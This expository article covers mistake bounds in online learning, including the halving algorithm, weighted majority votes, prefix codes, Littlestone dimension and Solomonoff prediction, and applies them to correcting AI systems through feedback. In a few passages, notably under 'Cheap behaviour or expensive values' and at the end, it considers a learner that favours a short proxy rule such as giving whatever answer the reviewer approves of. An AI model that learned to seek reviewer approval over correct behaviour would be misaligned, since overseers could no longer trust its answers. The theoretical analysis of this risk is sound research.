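# Mistake bounds that depend on the description length of the target

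## Learning from corrections, and why the number of possible rules matters

A mistake bound is a guaranteed limit on the total number of wrong predictions a learning algorithm makes, whatever order the cases come in. Mistake bounds belong to online learning, the part of machine learning theory that studies algorithms that learn from each prediction as they go, with no separate training period. For some of these algorithms, the number of mistakes is at most the length in bits of the shortest description, in a fixed code, of the rule the algorithm is supposed to learn, no matter how many candidate rules it started with.

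The result is relevant to the practice of AI safety. Developers correct AI systems largely by finding failures and training against them, and they cannot list in advance every situation a system will meet. They would like to know whether they must work through closer to ten thousand failures or a hundred billion. The same theory gives both figures, under different assumptions.

### The setting

Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, divided learning into a sequence of rounds. In each round, the learner receives a case, responds 0 or 1, and then finds out whether the response was correct. For example, a spam filter lets each incoming message through or blocks it, and the user objects if the filter got it wrong. A hypothesis is a candidate rule that maps each case to a response, and the target is the hypothesis that gives the correct response in every round.

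Most learning theory assumes that past and future cases come from one fixed source, so a sample of past cases is a fair guide to future ones. Online learning drops this assumption. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) allow the sequence of cases to be random, fixed in advance, or chosen by an adversary who adapts to the learner, as spammers do when they reword messages that a filter has blocked. This makes online learning an attractive model of deployed AI systems, whose users, some of them hostile, bring cases unlike any in the training data.

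Another restriction has to replace the missing one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that without such a restriction, an adversary could present the same case in every round, wait for the prediction and declare the opposite answer correct, so the mistakes would never stop. The usual restriction is realizability, meaning that the target is among the hypotheses the learner considers.

A mistake bound limits how many mistakes a learner makes, but not when it makes them. As Littlestone notes, an adversary can repeat a single easy case for as long as it likes before presenting cases the learner has yet to master. A learner with a mistake bound of 20 may make its twentieth mistake after ten years without an error.

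### Patching as online learning

Correcting an AI system one failure at a time is roughly the same process. A hypothesis corresponds to a complete specification of one way the system could behave in every situation, and the target is the behaviour the developers intend. A mistake is an observed failure, and the update is any change the developers make in response, such as retraining the model on the failure.

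Learning from corrections most closely matches a model due to the computer scientist Dana Angluin, in which the learner proposes a whole rule and a teacher either accepts it or returns one case on which the rule is wrong. Littlestone showed that learning in this model is closely related to learning with a bounded number of mistakes. A developer who ships a model and waits for bug reports is in the learner's position, and the users are the teachers.

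The first assumption behind the correspondence is realizability, meaning that some version of the system behaves as intended in every case that will come up. If no available hypothesis is perfect, theorists use a different measure. *Algorithms and Uncertainty* (Devanur, 2017), for example, uses regret, which is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best hypothesis in the class. A learner with low regret still makes many mistakes if the best hypothesis does.

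The feedback must also be correct. Reviewers who approve a persuasive wrong answer, or mark down a right one, give the learner false labels. And the learner must get feedback every time it fails, because it learns nothing from a mistake that nobody notices and can make it again.

Finally, the learner may use unlimited computation. Littlestone ignores running time when proving his first bounds, as do Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and the algorithm below is far too slow to run in practice.

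The restriction to two responses matters less, because a system that writes text can also fit this form if each case is a situation paired with a proposed reply and the response is a decision on whether to send that reply.

### The halving algorithm

The simplest good learner in this setting is the halving algorithm. The idea goes back at least to Barzdin and Freivalds in 1972, and the name comes from Littlestone's paper. The algorithm keeps a list of all the hypotheses that have agreed with every correct answer so far. When a case arrives, it gives the answer that most hypotheses on the list predict. After seeing the correct answer, it removes every hypothesis that got the case wrong.

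The proof of its bound is short. Suppose there are N hypotheses at the start. Whenever the algorithm makes a mistake, at least half of the list voted for the wrong response, and all of those hypotheses go. After M mistakes, then, at most N × 2^(-M) hypotheses remain. The target never votes wrongly, so it never leaves the list, and the list always contains at least one hypothesis. Hence 1 ≤ N × 2^(-M), which rearranges to

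M ≤ log2 N.

A learner that predicts by majority vote of the surviving hypotheses makes at most 19 mistakes if it starts with a million hypotheses, and at most 29 if it starts with a billion. A learner that instead follows any one surviving hypothesis can make as many as N - 1 mistakes when it starts with N, since each mistake may eliminate only the hypothesis it was following.

Littlestone notes that the same proof works if the algorithm updates its list only after mistakes. Developers who patch a system by logging its failures and ignoring its successes therefore keep the same worst-case mistake bound.

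A single wrong label, however, on a case that the target gets right makes the halving algorithm eliminate the target permanently. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, observe that if no hypothesis in the pool fits all the labels, the halving algorithm eventually eliminates every hypothesis and can no longer predict. They reduce a hypothesis's vote after an error instead of removing the hypothesis.

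The log2 N bound is the best possible for some classes and far too high for others, so the number of hypotheses is only a crude measure of difficulty. Schapire and Dudík (2003), in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, give the example of all possible ways to label d separate cases with 0 or 1. There are 2^d such hypotheses. An adversary can present each case once and contradict the learner every time, and some hypothesis will still fit all the answers, so the learner makes d mistakes, which is exactly log2 N. Littlestone considers the hypotheses that answer 1 on a single case and 0 on all others. With n yes-or-no attributes there are 2^n of them, so the bound is n mistakes, yet the halving algorithm makes at most one, because the first case on which the majority is wrong identifies the target.

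### Seven billion parameters

Even if it is crude, the measure applies to neural networks. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David remark that any class of hypotheses with a finite number of parameters, each stored in a finite number of bits, is finite. A language model with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 7 × 10^9 × 16 = 1.12 × 10^11 bits, and so 2^(1.12 × 10^11) possible settings. If each setting counts as one hypothesis, the halving algorithm makes at most 1.12 × 10^11 mistakes. At one correction per second, that many corrections would take about 3,500 years.

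This is an upper bound, and the true worst case may be much lower, because many settings produce identical behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes nothing. Schapire and Dudík also show a lower bound. If the hypotheses can label some set of cases in every possible way, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least as many mistakes as there are cases in that set. A network that can memorise any labelling of some fixed set of a million cases can therefore be forced into a million mistakes, whichever deterministic learning algorithm its developers use. When nothing favours one behaviour over another in advance, a large model's flexibility can thus increase the number of corrections it needs.

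Suppose instead that the mistake bound equals the length of the target in bits. If the intended behaviour fits in 10,000 bits, which is 1,250 characters of plain text or a short computer program, the learner makes at most 10,000 mistakes. At one correction per second, correcting them all takes under three hours.

One way to get this ceiling is to run the halving algorithm over all programs of at most 10,000 bits, but somebody has to choose that cut-off beforehand. If the target turns out to need 10,001 bits, the problem is no longer realizable and the guarantee fails. A majority vote with unequal starting weights reaches the same ceiling without a cut-off. According to Littlestone and Warmuth, Barzdin and Freivalds had a similar result for infinite lists of functions, with an algorithm that makes only slightly more than log2 i mistakes when the target is the i-th function on the list. Writing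 the number i takes about log2 i bits, so the number of mistakes is roughly the length of the target's index in bits.

These bounds limit the number of mistakes but not the amount of computation. Taking a vote among all programs of up to 10,000 bits means running some 2^10,000 programs, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that even 2^1,000 far exceeds the number of atoms in the visible universe. Avoiding brute force does not always solve the problem. They also report that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn everything that small Boolean circuits compute, even when the problem is realizable. A short description therefore guarantees that few corrections suffice in principle, but not that a practical algorithm can make use of them.

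### Weights, codes and the Kraft inequality

For a mistake bound to depend on the target, the learner has to treat hypotheses unequally. It gives each hypothesis h a prior weight w(h), which is a share of the learner's initial credence, and the weights must sum to at most 1. Equal weights of 1/N recover the halving algorithm. In *Introduction to Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz derives unequal weights from a language that describes each hypothesis with a binary word (his example is the set of all Python programs). A hypothesis whose word has L bits has description length L and gets weight 2^(-L).

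Nothing so far ensures that these weights sum to at most 1. Four hypotheses with the words 0, 1, 00 and 01 would have weights adding up to 3/2. Those words are a bad code in another way too, since the string 00 could mean the third word or the first word twice. Both troubles disappear if the code is a prefix code, one in which no codeword is the beginning of another. A standard example, which Roughan (2013), in *Information Theory*, works through, has these four words:

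| Hypothesis | Codeword | Length L | Weight 2^(-L) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| B | 10 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 1/8 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 1/8 |

A reader can split the string 110010 only as 110, 0, 10, and recognises the end of each codeword on reaching it. The weights 2^(-L), where L is the length of a codeword, sum to exactly 1 for this code. In any binary prefix code they sum to at most 1, which is the Kraft inequality.

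Shalev-Shwartz proves Kraft's inequality with coin tosses. Suppose we toss a fair coin repeatedly, writing 0 for heads and 1 for tails, and stop as soon as the sequence is a codeword. The chance of stopping at a particular codeword of length L is 2^(-L), because no codeword begins with a shorter one. The tosses can end at only one codeword, so these chances add up to at most 1.

Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, a prefix code with those lengths exists. The code above reaches the inequality's limit, so a fifth hypothesis could be added only by lengthening one of the first four codewords. A plain code with two bits for each hypothesis also reaches the limit. Compared with that code, A's codeword is one bit shorter, and C's and D's are each one bit longer.

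A prefix code can give codewords of 10,000 bits or fewer to at most 2^10,000 hypotheses. The 7-billion-parameter model has 2^(1.12 × 10^11) settings, so any prefix code must give nearly all of them descriptions longer than 10,000 bits. Solomonoff's theory of prediction uses the most general kind of code, in which a description is a program for a fixed machine. The length of the shortest program that describes a hypothesis is its Kolmogorov complexity.

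### Cheap behaviour or expensive values

If an AI system learns by something like a vote weighted towards short descriptions, one can read the theory as good news. The intended behaviour covers an enormous number of situations, but it is a structured rule, so its description is far shorter than a table of its answers. If 10,000 bits are enough to write it down, the developers face at most 10,000 failures, regardless of the size of the network or how many strange behaviours it could also have produced.

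The same inequality gives a much weaker guarantee if no short text captures human values, which may be mostly exceptions and trade-offs. If the intended behaviour takes a billion bits to describe, the bound allows a billion mistakes, or almost 32 years of corrections at one per second. The learner would also start out strongly favouring shorter proxy rules, which are unintended rules that agree with the target on all or most of the feedback so far. For example, if the description of "give the answer the reviewer will approve of" is 1,000 bits shorter than the target's, that rule begins with 2^1,000 times the target's weight, and only cases on which the two disagree can close the gap.

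Littlestone and Warmuth describe a general tradeoff in which changing the initial weights lowers the mistake bound for some targets and raises it for others. They prove that for certain classes no other algorithm can do better. A preference for simplicity therefore helps if the intended behaviour is simple by the learner's own standard and hurts if it is not. Optimists and pessimists can agree on every theorem and still disagree about the description length of the intended behaviour in the code implied by the learner's initial preferences, which nobody has written down for a neural network.

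## A majority vote with unequal starting weights

The theorem that optimists and pessimists both accept takes only a small change to the halving algorithm. The learner still keeps every hypothesis that has answered all the cases correctly so far, but it adds up their prior weights where the halving algorithm counts heads. This weighted vote has three steps:

1. Before the first round, give each hypothesis h its prior weight w(h).
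2. When a case arrives, add up the weights of the surviving hypotheses that answer 1, and of those that answer 0. Give the answer with the larger total, and break ties in any way.
3. After seeing the correct answer, delete every hypothesis that got the case wrong. The others keep their weights.

The proof is the one for the halving algorithm, with weight in place of number. The total surviving weight is at most 1 at the start, and each mistake removes at least half of it, which leaves at most 2^(-M) after M mistakes. The target keeps its full weight throughout. Hence w(target) ≤ 2^(-M), which rearranges to

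M ≤ log2(1/w(target)).

For a target of description length L, with weight 2^(-L), the bound is L mistakes.

Suppose the four hypotheses A, B, C and D have codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, and the target is C. The adversary begins with a case on which A answers 0 and the others answer 1, so each answer has total weight 1/2. If the learner breaks the tie in favour of 0, it makes a mistake and deletes A. A case that separates B from C and D then gives a tie at 1/4 each, and a case that separates C from D gives a tie at 1/8 each. If the learner breaks every tie wrongly, it makes three mistakes, which is the length of C's codeword. If the target were A, the learner could make only one mistake.

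The usual source for this bound is Littlestone and Warmuth, who cover unequal weights in a single sentence. They prove a general theorem about pools of prediction algorithms and state its corollary for equal weights. They then remark that, for unequal weights, the logarithm of the pool's size becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the total starting weight to the starting weight of the algorithm in question.

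For an infinite list of hypotheses, Littlestone and Warmuth give the i-th one the weight 1/(i(i + 1)), so the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on sum to 1. If the target is i-th on the list, the learner makes at most log2(i(i + 1)) mistakes, or 39 for the millionth hypothesis. No computer can add up infinitely many weights, so they also describe a version in which only a finite part of the list votes, which raises the mistake bound by just one. The learner extends that part after mistakes, and the remaining hypotheses have too little total weight to matter. With these weights, 3 hypotheses vote at the beginning and 270,335 vote after ten mistakes.

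### What a short description costs the other hypotheses

Suppose there are 1,024 hypotheses. With equal weights, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, whichever hypothesis is the target. If a designer instead gives one hypothesis a 2-bit codeword, and so a weight of 1/4, the other 1,023 must share the remaining 3/4. They cannot all keep 10-bit codewords, because their weights would total 1,023/1,024. One way to fit them in is to leave 513 at 10 bits and move 510 to 11 bits, which uses the available weight exactly. The bound for the favoured hypothesis then falls from 10 mistakes to 2, and the bound for each of the 510 rises from 10 to 11.

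A steeper prior makes this more obvious. In the last row below, the hypotheses have codewords of 1 bit, 2 bits, 3 bits and so on (the last two both have 1,023 bits).

| Prior over 1,024 hypotheses | Lowest mistake bound | Highest mistake bound | Average over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One favourite with 2 bits | 2 | 11 | 10.49 |
| Lengths 1, 2, 3, ... | 1 | 1,023 | 512.5 |

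No prior can bring the average below 10. In general, for N hypotheses and any weights that sum to at most 1, the average of log2(1/w) is at least log2 N. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the average of several numbers' logarithms is never more than the logarithm of their average. The average weight is at most 1/N, so the average of log2 w is at most log2(1/N). Changing the sign of both sides gives the result. The average of log2(1/w) equals log2 N only if every weight is 1/N.

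This argument gives each target the same importance. If some targets come up more often than others, a prior that favours them lowers the expected bound. In the example, the 2-bit codeword lowers the expected bound if the favourite is the target in more than about 6% of the problems the learner faces. The designer's choice of weights reflects a guess about which targets are likely, and equal weights assume that all targets are equally likely.

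The argument is also about guarantees, and the actual number of mistakes can be lower. In Littlestone's example, where each hypothesis answers 1 on a single case, the halving algorithm makes at most one mistake. Littlestone and Warmuth identify classes where this cannot happen. In these classes, for every way of dividing the hypotheses into two groups, there is a case on which one group answers 0 and the other answers 1. For any deterministic learner, let M_i be the largest number of mistakes it makes when the i-th hypothesis is the target. They prove that the sum of all the 2^(-M_i) must be less than 2.

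The adversary gives each hypothesis i a weight of 2^(-M_i). In each round it presents a case that splits the surviving weight about evenly, then declares the learner's answer wrong, so the weight falls by only about half. If the weights initially summed to 2 or more, some hypothesis i would still fit all the answers after the learner had made more than M_i mistakes. The sum must therefore be less than 2. By the averaging argument, the average of M_i over the N possible targets must then exceed log2 N - 1, which is 9 for 1,024 hypotheses.

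Littlestone and Warmuth call the condition rather strong. A class of N hypotheses meets it only if there are at least 2^N different cases. For most classes, the best possible mistake bound lies between the bounds in this example and the one-mistake example, and the size of the class does not determine where.

### When no hypothesis is perfect

As with the halving algorithm, a single wrong label can make the weighted vote delete its target. In step 3, the learner therefore now multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that disagreed with the label by a factor b between 0 and 1, instead of deleting it.

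The proof barely changes. When the learner makes a mistake, at least half of the total weight belongs to hypotheses that voted wrongly, so the total falls to at most (1 + b)/2 of its previous value. After M mistakes the total is at most ((1 + b)/2)^M. A hypothesis that has made m mistakes of its own still has weight w × b^m, and the total cannot be smaller than that. Taking logarithms gives

M ≤ (log2(1/w) + m log2(1/b)) / log2(2/(1 + b)).

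With b = 1/2, the denominator is log2(4/3), or about 0.415, and the bound becomes

M ≤ 2.41 (m + log2(1/w)).

Chan (2021) derives the same figure for equal weights in *Notes 6*. In this bound, m counts every round in which the hypothesis disagrees with the feedback, whether the hypothesis or the reviewer was wrong. For a target of 10,000 bits and perfect feedback, the bound is about 24,100 mistakes, compared with 10,000 for the vote that deletes hypotheses. If reviewers give the wrong answer 1,000 times, it rises to about 26,500. M likewise counts the learner's disagreements with the feedback, so it omits rounds in which the learner repeats a reviewer's error.

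The bound holds for every hypothesis, so the one with the smallest m + log2(1/w) gives the lowest upper bound on mistakes. A hypothesis that takes 1,000 bits to describe and makes 500 mistakes gives a bound of about 3,600, whereas one that takes 50,000 bits and makes no mistakes gives a bound of about 120,000. The vote may therefore make few mistakes because a short hypothesis is roughly right.

As b approaches 1, the multiplier on m falls towards 2, but the multiplier on log2(1/w) grows without limit. With b = 3/4, the mistake bound is about 2.2m + 5.2 log2(1/w), which is better when the feedback is poor and worse when the target is long.

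No deterministic learner can get below 2 mistakes for each error of the best hypothesis. To show this, Littlestone and Warmuth take two hypotheses that disagree on some case and let the adversary present that case 2m + 1 times, contradicting the learner every time. One of the two hypotheses agrees with the majority of the answers, so it makes at most m mistakes, while the learner makes 2m + 1. A randomised learner can do better by answering 1 with probability equal to the share of the weight that favours 1. If the adversary must fix the correct answer before the learner draws its random number, the expected number of mistakes with b = 1/2 is at most 1.39 (m + log2(1/w)).

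The target can also change, as when people change their minds about what they want. Littlestone and Warmuth handle this by setting a floor below which the learner never reduces a weight, so that a hypothesis with a bad record can recover quickly. With 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, b = 1/2 and a floor near a quarter of the current average weight, the learner makes at most 67 mistakes for each new target, compared with 24 for a target that never changes. The floor is the same for every hypothesis, regardless of description length. After a change, their mistake bound depends on the number of hypotheses, and it is no lower for a simple new target than for a complicated one.

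Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1994), in *On-line Prediction and Conversion Strategies*, deal with imperfect hypotheses differently. They replace each hypothesis with variants, each of which reverses its answers in a different set of rounds. If a hypothesis makes j mistakes, one of its variants reverses exactly those j answers and is perfect, so the halving algorithm works on the variants. There are many variants, but the mistake bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. For 1,024 hypotheses, the best of which makes at most 10 mistakes, their method guarantees at most 40 mistakes, compared with 48 for the weighted vote with b = 1/2. Their method requires the learner to know the limit of 10 in advance.

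### From few mistakes back to a short description

So far, a short description has implied few mistakes. The converse is also approximately true, and the proof again reverses the answers in the rounds with mistakes.

Suppose a deterministic learner makes M mistakes in T rounds. Someone who has the learner's program and the list of cases, but none of the correct answers, can recover every answer from a list of the rounds in which the learner was wrong. They run the program on the first case and reverse its prediction if round 1 is on the list. Since there are only two possible answers, the result is correct. They give it to the program as feedback and go on to the next case.

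The number of ways to choose M rounds out of T is the binomial coefficient C(T, M), so the list takes about log2 C(T, M) bits. With T = 1,000,000 and M = 100, this is about 1,470 bits. Stating T and M takes about 40 more. Writing out the answers directly would take a million bits.

The answers to all the cases therefore have a description no longer than the learner's program plus about 1,500 bits. Suppose the target's answers cannot be described in fewer than 100,000 bits, even given the cases. A learner that makes only 100 mistakes must then have a program of at least about 98,500 bits. A learner can make few mistakes only if the target's answers have a short description or its program already contains most of the information in them. The program includes any parameters the learner starts with, so a pretrained model can contain a great deal of information.

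A learner with a shorter program has to make more mistakes. If the program has 10,000 bits and describing the answers takes 100,000, the list of mistakes must supply the other 90,000 bits, which takes at least 11,400 mistakes in a million rounds. The weighted vote's upper bound for a target of that length is much higher, at 100,000 mistakes, because one mistake can provide much more than one bit. Learning which of a million rounds contained a mistake provides up to 20 bits.

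The argument applies only to the answers in the T rounds that took place, and a very complicated target can give simple answers to the cases that happen to come up. It also assumes that the person decoding the answers already has the cases, which may contain a lot of information.

A related result concerns sample compression schemes, which keep a few labelled cases from a larger set and reconstruct the labels of the others from them. *Online learning of quantum processes* (2024) proves that any class with a learner that updates only after mistakes, and makes a limited number of them, has such a scheme. It notes that the connection was already known for yes-or-no functions. The scheme keeps the cases the learner got wrong, since only those cases changed the learner.

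Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, reaches a similar conclusion about predictors that must work for many targets. Given any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, one can easily write a second program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is wrong about every bit of the sequence this generates, and the second program is only a fixed number of bits longer than the first. So a predictor that eventually learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits or more.

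This is consistent with the weighted vote, because a short program cannot carry out the vote among all programs of up to n bits that would learn every one of those sequences. Some programs run forever without producing an answer, and no general method can tell which, so a vote that waited for them would never finish. Legg's predictor contains the number of programs of up to n bits that keep producing output, and it runs all the programs side by side until that many have answered. Writing down this number takes about n bits, which is the extra length that his theorem requires.

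Legg's theorem is about learning a sequence eventually, which can be much easier than learning it with few mistakes. He gives the example of a long random string followed by zeros forever. A predictor that always answers 0 learns this sequence, but it gets about half of the random string wrong first.

### Classes too large for a list of weights

Some classes have too many hypotheses for any prior to give each one positive weight. At most 2^k hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(-k) or more, so the hypotheses with positive weight can always be put on a numbered list. One class has a hypothesis for each real number, which answers 1 for that number and 0 for all others. The real numbers cannot be put on a numbered list, so any prior must give nearly all of these hypotheses weight zero. A learner that answers 0 until it is corrected still makes at most one mistake on this class.

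The Littlestone dimension measures the difficulty of a class without using weights. It is defined using a tree with a case at each branching point. The adversary presents the case at the top, goes left if the answer is 0 and right if it is 1, and presents the next case there. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some hypothesis gives all the answers along it. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters, or infinite if the class shatters complete trees of every depth. The class in the last paragraph has dimension 1. A finite class of N hypotheses has dimension at most log2 N, since each path needs a separate hypothesis.

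As *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts, Littlestone showed that the best possible mistake bound for a class equals its Littlestone dimension. An adversary with a shattered tree of depth d can contradict the learner d times in a row. The learner can limit itself to d mistakes by always choosing the answer whose supporting hypotheses have the larger dimension, because each mistake then lowers the dimension of the surviving hypotheses. If a mistake left the dimension at d, the hypotheses supporting each answer would have dimension d, and joining their two trees beneath that case would give a shattered tree of depth d + 1, which is impossible for a class of dimension d.

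This gives one bound for the whole class. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) studies when a learner can instead have a bound that depends on the target, as the weighted vote does. In this setting, called non-uniform online learning, the target is fixed beforehand and the learner must make finitely many mistakes. The limit on mistakes may differ between targets but must hold for every sequence of cases. Lu proves that such a learner exists exactly when the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension, meaning that it can be divided into a numbered list of such classes.

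For one direction of the proof, suppose the class divides into pieces numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., where piece n has dimension d_n. Lu's learner runs the best algorithm for each piece in parallel. In each round, it follows the algorithm with the smallest sum of mistakes so far and piece number. If the target is in piece k, that sum never exceeds d_k + k for piece k's algorithm. The learner therefore follows only the first d_k + k algorithms and makes at most d_k + k mistakes while following each one, for a total of at most (d_k + k)^2.

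For the other direction, suppose some learner has a limit on its mistakes for each target, and let group n contain the hypotheses with a limit of n. The learner makes at most n mistakes on any target in group n, so the group has dimension at most n.

Lu's theorem only requires the bound to be finite, and the weighted vote gives a much smaller one. Littlestone and Warmuth's noisy bound applies to any pool of algorithms, so it covers the algorithms for the pieces. With a starting weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) for piece k and b = 1/2, the learner makes at most 2.41 (d_k + log2(k(k + 1))) mistakes. The d_k term, the dimension of piece k, accounts for learning within the piece, and the logarithm accounts for identifying it. For a target in the tenth piece, with dimension 5, the bound is 28, compared with 225 from Lu's formula. Lu points out a tradeoff in dividing the class, because smaller pieces have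 lower dimensions but there are more of them to number.

Whether a learner can have a finite mistake limit for every threshold rule depends on which cut-offs are allowed. Each rule answers 1 for every number from some cut-off c upwards and 0 below it. The adversary can always present a number between the highest case that was 0 and the lowest that was 1, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite. If c must be a fraction, the rules can be put on a list, with each rule as a separate piece of dimension 0, so the learner has a finite limit for every target. If c can be any real number, the class cannot be divided into a list of pieces that each have finite dimension. The adversary can then make any deterministic learner wrong in every round while keeping all the answers consistent with one fixed c.

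When no hypothesis is perfect, the same condition determines whether a learner can compete with the best one. Lu shows that the learner's expected regret after T rounds grows roughly with the square root of T if the class divides in this way, and can otherwise grow almost as fast as T.

Bounds that depend on the target also require the target to stay fixed. *Computable universal online learning* (Kalociński and Steifer, 2025) uses the example of all rules on the whole numbers that answer 1 only finitely many times. These rules can be listed, so each has a finite mistake bound. But suppose the adversary may change its target, as long as some rule in the class fits all its answers so far. Any finite set of answers fits such a rule, so the adversary can contradict the learner forever. At each point, the learner has made no more mistakes than there are bits in the shortest description of a rule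 that fits so far, but that length keeps growing. Developers who decide what they want only as each case comes up may be closer to this adversary than to a teacher with a fixed rule in mind. A single bound for the whole class holds whether or not the adversary commits to a rule.

Kalociński and Steifer also ask whether a computer program can do the learning. If a program can list the hypotheses in a class and the class has a single mistake bound, some computable learner also has a single mistake bound. Without a single bound, there may be no computable learner that makes only finitely many mistakes. They construct a class that a program can list and that some learner can master with finitely many mistakes, even against an adversary that changes its mind, but no computable learner can do the same. The adversary's answers can follow a pattern that no program produces, even though every hypothesis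 in the class is a program.

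## Solomonoff's bound on total prediction error

The weighted vote assumes that every case has one correct answer, which the target always gives. But much of what a learner has to predict is partly random. The user of a spam filter may block a newsletter on Monday and let a similar one through on Friday, so a hypothesis can at best assign a probability to each response. As Hutter recounts in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method in 1964 for predicting such sequences without knowing the probabilities behind them. In 1978 he proved that the method's total error, over an unlimited number of predictions, is at most proportional to the Kolmogorov complexity of the process that generates the data.

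### The Bayes mixture

The learner reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and, before each symbol, states the probability that it will be a 1. A hypothesis h does the same, so the probability h(x) that it assigns to a finite sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gave to the symbols in x. The target p is now the hypothesis whose probabilities generate the sequence. A deterministic rule is the special case in which p always gives the correct symbol probability 1. The sequence can also consist of answers to separate cases, as before, because the argument below uses only the probabilities of the answers.

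The Bayes mixture predicts with a weighted average of all the hypotheses:

q(x) = the sum over all h of w(h) × h(x).

After each symbol, the learner multiplies every hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that symbol. Suppose one hypothesis always assigns probability 0.9 to a 1, another always assigns it 0.5, and each starts with weight 1/2. The mixture then assigns probability 0.7 to a 1 at the first step. If a 1 comes up, the weights become 0.45 and 0.25, and the mixture's probability for another 1 rises to about 0.76. A hypothesis that gave the observed symbol probability 0 loses all its weight, as in the deletion step of the weighted vote.

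One of the mixtures that Solomonoff proposed includes every computable hypothesis, meaning every hypothesis whose probabilities some program can calculate. The weights depend on a reference machine, which is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. K(h) is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes this machine calculate h's probabilities, and the weight of h is w(h) = 2^(-K(h)). The programs form a prefix code, so the weights sum to at most 1. There are infinitely many computable hypotheses, but each has a positive weight because its shortest program has finite length.

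### The total error

The proof needs only one fact about the mixture. Since q(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w(p) × p(x),

q(x) ≥ w(p) × p(x)

for every sequence x. However long the sequence grows, the target's probability for it is never more than 1/w(p) times the mixture's.

To turn this into a statement about errors, score each prediction by its log loss, which is ln(1/r) if the predictor gave probability r to the symbol that came up. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.105, one of 0.5 costs 0.693 and one of 0.1 costs 2.303. Losses add up where probabilities multiply, so the mixture's total loss on x is ln(1/q(x)) and the target's is ln(1/p(x)). Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

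mixture's loss - target's loss ≤ ln(1/w(p)) = K(p) ln 2.

If K(p) is 1,000 bits, the mixture's total loss never exceeds the target's by more than 693, however long the sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, stresses that this limit holds on each possible sequence. It holds even if p did not generate the data, and it applies to every hypothesis in the mixture at once.

If p does generate the data, the bound also limits how far the mixture's probabilities can be from the true ones. The expected excess loss in a round is then the relative entropy between the two predictions, and a standard inequality makes it at least twice the squared difference between them. For example, if the target's probability is 0.9 and the mixture's is 0.7, the expected excess loss is 0.116 and twice the squared difference is 0.08. Adding up over all rounds gives

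expected sum of squared errors ≤ ½ K(p) ln 2, or about 0.35 K(p).

Many presentations omit the ½ because they add the squared errors for the symbols 0 and 1. With only two symbols these errors are equal, so the bound doubles to K(p) ln 2. Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves this form for any finite set of symbols. In Solomonoff's best-known version, the weights come from feeding random coin tosses to the reference machine, and the bound then includes an extra constant that does not depend on the target.

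An infinite sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the mixture's predictions converge to the target's with probability 1.

### From probabilities back to mistakes

For a deterministic target, the log-loss bound implies the mistake bound of the weighted vote. Suppose the learner always guesses the symbol with the higher probability under the mixture. Whenever the guess is wrong, the mixture gave the actual symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss on that symbol is at least ln 2. The target has zero loss, so the mixture's total loss is at most K ln 2, and the learner makes at most K mistakes.

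When the target is random, even a predictor that knows p will make mistakes. Hutter therefore compares the learner with an informed predictor, which knows p and always guesses the likelier symbol. If the informed predictor makes E mistakes on average in the first n rounds, the learner makes on average at most

E + H + √(4EH + H²),

where H is the expected excess log loss over those rounds and is at most K ln 2. Setting E = 0 gives 2H, or about 1.39K mistakes for a deterministic target. This is weaker than the K derived above, because Hutter's proof goes through squared errors.

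Hutter needed a separate theorem because the squared-error bound does not bound the number of mistakes. For example, if the chance of a mistake in round n were about 1/n² for the informed predictor and about 1/n for the learner, the squared differences would have a finite sum, but the informed predictor would make finitely many mistakes on average and the learner infinitely many. Hutter's theorem shows that this cannot happen.

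Suppose K is 1,000 bits and the target gives one of the two symbols probability 0.9 in every round, so that even the informed predictor is wrong 10% of the time. H is then at most 693, and the theorem gives these ceilings:

| Rounds | Informed predictor's expected mistakes | Ceiling on the learner's extra mistakes | Ceiling on the learner's mistake rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,497 | 35.0% |
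| 100,000 | 10,000 | 6,004 | 16.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 17,359 | 11.7% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 53,353 | 10.5% |

The bound on extra mistakes grows with the number of rounds because the theorem also covers targets whose probabilities are very close to 1/2, where a tiny error in the mixture can change the guess. For this target, a direct calculation gives a much smaller bound. The learner's guess differs from the informed predictor's only if the mixture gives the likelier symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, and each such round has an expected excess loss of at least 0.368. The expected number of such rounds is therefore at most 693/0.368, or about 1,880. Each adds 0.8 of a mistake on average, so the expected number of extra mistakes is at most about 1,500, however long the learner runs.

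The weighted vote with b = 1/2 has a much weaker guarantee here. If the rule "guess the likelier symbol" also takes 1,000 bits, the vote's bound for a million rounds is about 243,000 mistakes, versus about 117,000 for the mixture. The vote's bound holds even if an adversary puts the wrong labels where they do the most damage, whereas Hutter's assumes random errors whose probabilities the target describes. The target in Hutter's bound is therefore the whole process that produces the feedback, including the reviewers' errors. If reviewers usually approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the mixture learns to predict their approval.

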